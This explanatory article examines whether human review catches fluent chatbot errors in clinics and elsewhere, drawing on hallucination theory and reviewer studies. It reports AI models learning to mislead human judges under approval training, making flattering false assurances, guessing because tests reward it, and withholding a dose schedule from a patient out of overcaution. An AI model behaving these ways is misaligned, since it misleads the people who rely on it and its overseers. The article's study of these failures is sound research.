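# Human Review of Chatbot Answers: Can It Catch Fluent Errors?

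## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

A human in the loop is a person who can check, change or stop an automated system's output before it takes effect. Hospitals, schools, courts and software companies now use the phrase when discussing chatbots, products that let people converse with large language models. Chatbots produce smooth, confident prose whether or not the content is true, and the usual safeguard is to have someone read the text before anyone relies on it.

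*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several large US health systems where a language model drafts replies to patients' messages, and a clinician either edits the draft or writes a reply from scratch. They adopted these tools because messages from online portals, which nearly 90% of US health systems run, have overwhelmed many clinicians' inboxes. By September 2024, about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using such a tool, according to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024). The clinician's approval matters a good deal, because in one simulated test summarised in the review, with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the drafts carried a risk of severe harm or death.

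A large language model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting the weights whenever it predicts wrongly, and then train it further, partly by rewarding the answers that people prefer. To produce a reply, the program computes a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Newer models write out intermediate steps before the answer, generating them in the same way. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a web search or a feed from the patient's record. The prediction itself does not include checking the finished sentence against that record.

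### Four arrangements under one name

The doctor who approves each draft carries out prior review, in which a person checks every output before anyone sends it or acts on it. Prior review can stop only the errors that the reviewer recognises. Fox News reported that a Colorado patient with a runny nose received a message suggesting a leak of brain fluid because a nurse had not proofread the draft carefully. Patients are a weak second check because several health systems do not disclose the use of AI in these messages, officials there told The New York Times.

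It is cheaper to have a person review only the cases that the system refers. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals, in a pilot of Doctronic's software that covers about 190 common drugs. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the software refers uncertain cases to a physician and sends the other renewals directly to the pharmacy. In early results relayed by Human Progress, the software referred 28% of cases, and physicians judged about a third of those referrals overcautious. When it recommended renewal, at least one of two physicians agreed 97% of the time. This test is lenient because a case counts as agreement even if the other physician objected.

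Reviewing only the answers a model flags as uncertain catches errors in those answers but misses the ones stated confidently. This is a serious gap if *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is right that models cannot reliably signal uncertainty. A clinic that applied this rule to patient messages would send out a wrong but confident draft without anyone reading it.

Later review happens after the output has gone out. Strictly speaking it falls outside the definition of a human in the loop, though companies offer it as the same kind of protection. The Utah pilot uses it too, and accounts of the numbers differ. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* has physicians checking the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported prior review of the first 250 renewals in each category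 of medication, followed by a random sample of 10%. (Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.)

Later review can protect future patients by exposing a recurring fault, but it comes too late for a patient who has already taken the prescribed medicine. How soon it exposes the fault depends on the size of the sample. With a 10% sample, the chance that at least one of *k* wrong renewals is inspected is 1 − 0.9^*k*. That chance passes one half only after seven wrong renewals and reaches 90% after 22, even if the inspector recognises every error. Wu and colleagues make the general point that reviewing samples cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures.

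Finally, the user may be the only reviewer, as when the patient skips the portal, asks a chatbot at home and acts on the answer. Patients can catch errors about things they know firsthand, such as an allergy or a past operation, and may do so better than a hurried doctor. But they are badly placed to catch errors in the answer itself when they asked about something they didn't know. They also cannot count on the answer to include a warning. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested four leading models on business scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. This caveat appeared in 92–100% of answers when the prompt invited academic scrutiny, but in 7–18% when it asked for practical advice. The scenarios were not medical, but most people who consult a chatbot alone want advice.

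### What the reviewer has to do

Vinay Reddy, a family doctor at UNC Health, described a draft message assuring a patient that she had received a hepatitis B vaccine. The software had no access to her vaccination records, according to Futurism's account of a New York Times story. If a doctor finds that draft in the inbox on a busy afternoon, five things have to go right for the sentence to be removed before the message is sent.

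The doctor has to notice that something may be wrong, which is hard when the sentence is polite, grammatical and just what a doctor might have written. The Colorado nurse presumably knew that a runny nose seldom means a brain fluid leak, but that knowledge didn't help because the nurse had barely read the message.

A doctor who suspects an error then has to check it, which requires knowledge or a source. To find out whether this patient had this vaccine, the doctor needs a record, because medical training can't answer that question. If the patient had the injection at another clinic, the doctor may not be able to get the record, but can still delete the assurance or ask the patient.

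Checking a draft takes time, which the tool was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing drafts than they would have spent writing the replies. In one live trial covered by Hu and colleagues, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. A clinic that allots only enough time to skim a draft has in effect decided not to have it checked against the vaccination record.

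The reviewer also needs the authority to change the output. A doctor answering portal messages has this authority, but a clinic could easily remove it, for instance by giving the inbox to an assistant who may send drafts but not change their medical content. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* discusses an imaginary hospital where doctors review treatment plans from a system called DocBot. If those doctors cannot change the plans, patients who expect a human to hear their objections are mistaken.

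The reviewer also has to use that authority. A doctor who half suspects the sentence is wrong may still send it because the drafts are usually fine. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. It can lead to overreliance, which means accepting an output that is wrong. Overreliance can also occur without automation bias, when a tired reviewer never checks the output. Experience helps only in part, since even very experienced radiologists in one experiment rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was wrong. Reviewers can also fail to use good output. In a randomised study of 101 physicians, Wu and colleagues found that doctors working with an AI frequently left out valuable recommendations it had produced.

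Each step depends on the ones before it, so small weaknesses compound. To use invented numbers, if each of the five steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, review stops 0.9^5, or about 59%, of errors. Making one step perfect would raise that only to 66%. For the same reason, a clinic gains little from training doctors to be sceptical if it leaves them no time to check.

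### False statements and missing ones

The vaccine sentence is a hallucination, meaning a statement by a model that is false or unsupported but presented as fact. It would be a hallucination even if the patient had received the vaccine, because nothing available to the software supported it. A reviewer who checks only whether a sentence is plausible will let such sentences through.

Scholars disagree about whether hallucinations count as misinformation. Some reserve the word for what people spread through bias, motivated reasoning or an attempt to deceive, and a language model has no such beliefs or motives. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) defines misinformation broadly as any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whatever the cause, and disinformation as the deliberate kind. Shao therefore begins by calling hallucination a form of misinformation, yet concludes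 that the two are technically and conceptually different.

The disagreement has some practical importance because many existing remedies, such as prompts to consider a source's accuracy, assume a communicator with an intention. A reader can ask what a salesman stands to gain, but that kind of question doesn't help with the vaccine sentence. Still, a false assurance leaves the patient just as unprotected if nobody meant to mislead her. For judging a safeguard, it is therefore better to define misinformation broadly, as false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

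Both terms apply to words on the page, but a harmful omission is the absence of something the reader needed, such as a warning sign or an instruction to come in today. Every sentence in the answer may still be true. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) uses 60 clinical scenarios to measure such omissions separately from harmful statements. In one, a patient has ten days of the sedative alprazolam left and no doctor willing to prescribe more, and asks how to reduce the dose safely. All five graded answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus correctly warned that stopping suddenly is dangerous and suggested ways to find a prescriber, but none gave a schedule for reducing the dose. Someone proofreading these answers would have found nothing to correct. When the request came as a consultation from a psychiatrist, all five answers included a schedule.

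Gringras chose scenarios in which caution and helpfulness conflict, so the results don't measure how common omissions are in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues used 100 real cases in which doctors had written to specialists for advice. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

Omissions take more work to find than false statements. A reviewer can find a false statement by checking each sentence of the draft, but finding an omission requires working out independently what a good reply would contain and then comparing, which is much of the work the draft was meant to save. The reviewer's instructions also affect which errors are found. Gringras had an AI model score answers with a simple scoring guide, and it found no harmful omission in 477 of the 551 answers that a more detailed evaluation, also run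 by an AI but following a physician's protocol, had marked as having one. Two physicians who used the simple guide agreed with the model's scores about as well as with each other's, or better. Gringras concludes that the guide was at fault and that a better judge using it would miss the same kind of omission.

### From the control room to the clinic

Engineers met these difficulties long before chatbots. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, observed that designers who automate a process leave the operator to watch the machine and to do whatever they could not work out how to automate. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which little happens. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what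 they are. Skills fade without use, so the operator may be out of practice when the machine fails. The operator must also judge whether the machine is working properly, even though the company installed it because it did the work better than the operator.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* used "misuse" to mean over-reliance on automation, which can lead to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traced both complacency and automation bias to attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias affects both novices and experts, and neither training nor instructions prevent it.

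Not all of this carries over to a doctor with an inbox, who reviews each draft as a separate task instead of watching a dial for hours. There is also usually something to do, since *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly all drafts in live pilots needed some editing. But the finding about competing tasks fits a clinic well. Bainbridge's advice that "automatic systems should fail obviously" also applies, because a fluent draft with an invented vaccination does not fail obviously. Fluent prose plausibly makes automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, identified no study that had tested this directly.

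Bainbridge also predicted that people would stay in automated systems partly because the public would not accept high-risk systems without them. Human review is now the standard reassurance about chatbots. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, and *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* still recommends that a clinician review and edit every drafted message before release. The researcher Bitterman told TechTarget that a human in the loop is "an essential safety step" but "isn’t a single solution".

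In-Mind cites a growing number of studies in which people felt more comfortable with an AI system when a human was involved, while evidence that the human reduces errors remains limited. It also gives a numerical example of Bainbridge's last irony. If DocBot diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80% correctly, it is unclear how often a doctor could tell which of DocBot's answers are wrong.

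## Why are chatbot errors fluent, and why are they believed?

A language model almost never misspells a word, but it can repeatedly get a fact such as a birthday wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's date of birth and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. All three answers followed the requested format of day and month, so nothing in their form marked them as guesses.

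### Patterns and arbitrary facts

A chatbot's correct spelling and its wrong birthdays come from the same training process. In the first stage of training, a model learns to give high probability to text that resembles its training data. Spelling, grammar and the tone of a doctor's letter follow patterns that recur in millions of documents, so the model learns them well. Birthdays follow no pattern, but even when someone's date of birth appears in the training data only once, or never, the model still learns that a date belongs in that place in the sentence and supplies one.

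Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

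error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that someone could plausibly write. The last term, δ, compares how much probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold with how often such statements occur in the training text. Ordinary training keeps δ small. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small too, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So if a model can do no better than chance at telling real birthdays from invented ones, nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong. For spelling, which a model can learn to judge almost perfectly, the bound is close to zero. The errors that remain after training are therefore mostly ones that look right.

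The amount of error depends on how many facts are rare. According to Kalai and colleagues, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should hallucinate at least as often as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The full theorem subtracts some corrections, but they total about one percentage point for a well-calibrated model with a billion training examples. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave a simpler version, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

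Errors are concentrated among obscure facts, which reviewers are also least likely to know. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears in so many documents, but a reviewer would be quite likely to catch that mistake. The patient's hepatitis B vaccination is an extreme case of an obscure fact, since her record presumably appeared nowhere in the training text.

Some errors have causes other than a fact's rarity in the training data. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the rule for counting letters is simple. Models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters harder. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Models also repeat mistakes that people made in the training text. Better models and cleaner data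 can reduce both kinds of error, but not errors about facts missing from the data.

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a calculator and a fixed list of answers would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. Both can be right, because no program can answer every question correctly, but a program can decline the questions it would get wrong. The practical question is why chatbots so seldom decline.

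### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model can answer 70 correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 30 has a 25% chance of being right. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model answers "I don't know" to those 30, it scores 70. If it guesses, it scores 77.5 on average and gives 22.5 wrong answers. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right, which is why students rarely leave a multiple-choice question blank.

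The proposed remedy is to put a confidence target *t* in the instructions for each question and to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right is then worth

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) The model that guesses can now expect 70 + 7.5 − 67.5, or 10 points, while the model that admits ignorance still scores 70. Even with a target of 50%, where a wrong answer costs only one point, guessing brings the score down to 55.

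Few tests work like this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) likewise lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

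The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model would do if its developers cared about nothing except the score, not how much real hallucination comes from the tests. Developers also have a commercial reason to avoid "I don't know", since customers may not pay for a chatbot that says it often. Still, exam scoring is clearly wrong for a clinic, where a doctor would much rather read "I can't see her vaccination record" than a guess with a 25% chance of being right.

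### What training on approval adds

Further training can also make wrong answers more convincing. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, train a second program to predict those preferences, and adjust the chatbot's model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, has made chatbots much more useful, but raters can reward accuracy only when they can recognise it.

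*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tried to measure the effect on people who check answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write computer programs. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the story answers within three minutes, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests.

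Training the models on approval hardly improved their accuracy, but judges approved their output more often. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and for programs it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Before this training, the story model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. The judges spent at least as long checking after the training: they used the full three minutes on the stories both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

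Chandna, Fluri and Carroll read the experiment's code and found a serious flaw, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The program that predicted approval did not receive the story at all. A model can't learn to answer correctly under those conditions, so it is not surprising that this one learned to be convincing instead. When Chandna and colleagues restored the stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human part of the study.

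So the human results from Wen and colleagues support only a narrower claim, that people will accept more wrong answers, even with the source in front of them, if training rewards how an argument sounds and cannot reward whether it is true. They do not show that ordinary training on approval makes chatbots misleading. How closely commercial training resembles the training in that claim depends on how often raters can check what they are rating. A rater can check a recipe for missing steps fairly easily, but probably not a summary of case law.

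*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points the same way with a different design. It tested small Llama models as shopping assistants before and after training for user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the shopper wanted, the share of answers asserting that the product had it rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the assistant had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, false assurances rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. They concluded that it had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. The models had only 7 or 8 billion weights and were trained for immediate satisfaction, so the size of the effect tells us little about current chatbots. But the vaccine sentence has the same form, because the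 software had no record and the draft gave the answer the patient would have liked.

A suspicious reader might ask the chatbot whether it is sure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which this question changed 4–11% of answers. The researchers suspect that training on approval is responsible, because people usually ask for a second look when the first answer was bad. The question contains no information about the subject, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the first one was wrong.

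### How often are current models wrong?

Current models are much better than the ones in most of these experiments. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests what models can recall from training, without a web search, in fields such as law, health, business and software. A wrong answer cancels out a right one and declining carries no penalty, the same rule as a confidence target of 50%. In December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, led with 79% of questions right and a net score of 67. By subtraction, it got about 12% wrong and declined or only partly answered the other 9%, so it still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right.

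The same test reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including refusals. Google's Gemini 4 has the lowest rate, at 4%, but this does not mean that 4% of its answers are wrong. A model can get a low rate by often refusing to answer, which may be how a tiny model called LFM3-1.7B scored 8%, close behind the Gemini models. Errors are also more common on the test than in ordinary use, because its makers removed questions that had become too easy.

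*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test that measures the share of easy questions a model gets right every time. The best score was 92.4%, so even the leading model got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once. A school that tests a chatbot by asking each question once would miss many of those errors.

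Web search should reduce recall errors, since the model no longer has to remember the fact. It doesn't remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues say their analysis also covers models with search.

Some chatbot errors are particularly hard to catch because they are true of another year or place, and a reader may remember them as true. For the 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated information as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

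### Ease of reading as a sign of truth

People may believe these errors partly because of processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. People tend to rate a statement as truer when it is easier to process. Hasher and colleagues found in 1977 that repeating a statement made it seem more valid, and Reber and Schwarz got a similar effect in 1999 by printing statements in colours that were easier to read. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this research to explain why people trust chatbots, though the 1977 and 1999 experiments tested short statements and long predate chatbots.

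Trusting prose that reads easily is reasonable when polish goes together with knowledge, as it did for most of history. Writing a clear page about kidney disease took education and effort, and people who could do it were more likely than others to know something about kidneys. Zhang and colleagues borrow an idea from economics, that a signal is trustworthy only while it is hard to fake. Anyone can now get a clear page from a chatbot with almost no effort, whether or not the content is right.

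Readers can't use polish to tell a chatbot's true sentences from its false ones, because the model learned the style of both from the same text. A doctor who has approved fifty well-written, accurate drafts still can't tell from the writing whether the next one is accurate. Readers may still learn something about human authors from how polished their writing is.

### Can readers tell when a chatbot is wrong?

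In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge whether a chatbot's answers are correct. They gave 301 people in the US 40 questions each with a chatbot's answers, nearly always with an explanation. Some saw multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which chatbots do not normally display.

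Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The model's own confidence was higher for the right one 75–78% of the time. The participants' confidence was higher for the right one only 59–60% of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50%. So the model's numbers contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, and most of it did not reach the reader. (Even 78% is far too low to let a clinic skip the review.)

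Calibration, the match between confidence and how often the answer is right, was poor too. On the multiple-choice questions, people thought the chatbots were more accurate than they were. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimate. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% right and PaLM2 50%. Anyone who went by the chatbots' general reputation would have expected better. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

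A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while bare answers had about nine words and gave no reasons. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in those with long explanations. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their confidence was higher for the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with bare answers, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference. They did notice phrases such as "I am not sure", and both gaps narrowed when such phrases matched the model's own confidence.

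The multiple-choice participants also answered the questions themselves after seeing the chatbot's answer, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot was right on 39% of those questions, so overruling it did not improve the result. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects. Experts have more knowledge to judge by, but they miss errors too.

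Detail and tone also affect belief. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how likely a factual claim was to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion. They then read an AI response and rated the claim again, on a scale that did not allow exactly 50%. The responses had two levels of detail, with more or fewer facts, statistics and sources, and three tones: unsure, moderately confident and very confident. Each participant saw all six combinations.

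Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Very confident responses also moved people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. This suggests that a false answer may be most persuasive when it cites a source and sounds a little cautious. Participants also moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, especially when its tone was unsure. Many of those who did had misunderstood which side the AI had taken.

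In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply. Four physicians rated the model's answers, and 44% fell into the low-accuracy group, generally because most of the physicians doubted them. In a series of experiments, 300 people without medical training then each rated a selection of answers from the doctors and the model.

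In the first experiment, participants identified the source of an answer correctly 50–53% of the time, which is close to guessing. In the second, participants who did not know the source rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. They also said they would be likely to follow the advice, some of which was potentially harmful. "Low accuracy" is a loose category, since an answer could qualify because three physicians said "maybe". A current model would probably produce fewer such answers than the old one tested, but people would not necessarily be better at spotting them.

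In the most direct recent test, reported in September 2026, Zhang and colleagues had 81 people each read three short academic texts, on the history of silk, on matcha tea and on quantum computing. Some of the texts were false. One credited silk to an emperor of a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. When the texts had no label, people rated the false ones 6.28 on average and the true ones 5.78, on a scale from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*p* = .43).

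These results are too weak to show that people can't tell fluent falsehoods from truth. The researchers wrote the false texts themselves, to be as plausible as possible, and excluded anyone with expert knowledge of the topics. Among the unlabeled texts, the only true one was about quantum computing, and the false ones were about silk and matcha. People may find claims about quantum computing harder to believe than claims about matcha, whether or not they are true. The study also had so few ratings that it could have missed a modest ability to tell true texts from false ones.

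### Is it the fluency?

None of these four studies shows that fluency itself makes people believe a chatbot, because none presented the same claim in both smooth and clumsy prose while keeping everything else the same.

| Study | Ease of reading | Length | Detail | Stated confidence | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Not varied separately | Varied | Rose with length | Varied | All knew it was AI |
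| Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues | Not varied separately | Probably rose with detail | Varied | Varied | All knew it was AI |
| Shekar and colleagues, first two experiments | Differed, but not by design | Similar | Not controlled | Not controlled | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | High throughout | Matched | Similar | Similar tone | With and without |

Reber and Schwarz's study of coloured print comes much closer to isolating the effect of reading ease, because changing a sentence's colour doesn't change its content. It shows that ease can affect belief in a single statement, but not how large the effect would be for a whole page of medical advice, where readers have much more information to judge by.

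Shekar and colleagues provide the best hint from chatbot text that people trust answers because they are easy to read. Participants found the model's answers easier to understand than the doctors', with averages of about 4.5 and 4.3 out of 5, although neither length nor a standard readability score differed significantly. The doctors' answers look hastily typed and include misspellings like "circulaiton", which probably helps explain the difference. But the answers also differed in content, so it isn't clear that people trusted the model's answers because they were easier to read. Participants also trusted the accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had written them.

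The length results count against a simple fluency account, in which people take ease of reading as a sign of truth. "I am sure that the answer is [A]" is very easy to read, yet people trusted answers like this less than answers with 115 words of explanation. They seem to have taken the presence of reasons as a sign that the answer was well founded. Wu and Jobanputra's results on detail fit this explanation too. Comments from Zhang's participants fit the fluency account better. One participant reported judging accuracy by "how the text was worded and flowed". But people are not always right about what influenced them, and nobody in that study read a clumsy version.

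A weaker claim is better supported: polish may not make an answer much more convincing, but it removes signs that would otherwise make a reader suspicious. Wen's judges could easily catch a wrong answer when the argument for it changed sides halfway through, and they lost that clue when the arguments became consistent. A draft with an invented vaccination contains no such clue, so the doctor has no particular reason to open the record.

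If doctors believe drafts because they are easy to read, a clinic could make them more sceptical by having the software write less smoothly. If doctors miss errors because the wording gives no clue, clumsier drafts would only slow them down, since the false sentence about the vaccine would read no worse than the true sentences around it.

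## How often do expert reviewers catch the errors?

In recent experiments, doctors let through about a quarter to four fifths of the errors in output from a chatbot or similar system. The range is wide partly because reviewers can fail in several ways, and each experiment tests only one or two of them. Some reviewers skim past the error. Others read carefully but start from a wrong suggestion, accept a well-written reason for it, or raise an objection and then drop it.

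### Errors that go unnoticed

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on the everyday task of reviewing AI-drafted replies to patient portal messages. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area answered 18 patient messages in a simulation. Each message came with an AI draft, which the physician could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission.

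On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. Their detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches and corrects, was about one third. Only one of the 20 physicians addressed the errors in all four flawed drafts.

Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged. About 67% went out with the error still in them, so physicians edited another 22–32% without removing the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a physician checked the draft. A clinic that audits its doctors by counting how many drafts they change would give full credit to a doctor who made the greeting warmer but left in an invented vaccination.

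According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each error, so no single trick draft explains the average. The one perfect score could be luck, and doesn't show that some physicians reliably catch such errors. If every physician had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one of the 20 would catch all four.

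In a survey, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. Only one physician caught every error, so at least 17 of the 18 who called the drafts trustworthy let a faulty one through. Their good opinion is understandable, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, but a good opinion of the drafts in general doesn't help a doctor judge a particular one.

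All 20 physicians worked with AI drafts, so the study doesn't show how many of the same mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves. A doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact will miss the problem in a draft, and would also leave the warning out of their own reply. Missing the error is a failure of review whatever the cause, but only a comparison with unaided doctors could show how much of the failure comes from the draft.

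### Starting from a wrong suggestion

In diagnosis, a wrong suggestion can also change what the doctor looks for. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional references and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished.

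Half the physicians had access to ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to MedPath's listing of the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, they meant the errors to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported and opposed them, the final choice and sensible next steps, according to AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify* (2025).

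The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for the group with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. For the top diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

These averages include three cases in which both groups had the same kind of advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. If the others lost nothing, the physicians who consulted it lost around 40 points on the cases with flawed advice. This is a rough estimate, but it shows that an average can greatly understate the harm from flawed advice.

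Twenty hours of training clearly did not make these physicians safe reviewers. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. (A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tests whether a prompt at the moment of decision helps.)

The study also had no group that worked without AI, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. The comparison group had help that was presumably right most of the time. A physician in the other group who spotted all three errors and ignored the advice would still have had less help than a colleague with good advice.

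In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had thirteen family doctors in Spain hold a total of 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. A diagnostic assistant processed every conversation but displayed its suggestions in only about half of them. In the rest, it produced suggestions that the doctor could not see. The researchers picked hard cases but planted no errors, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the consultations.

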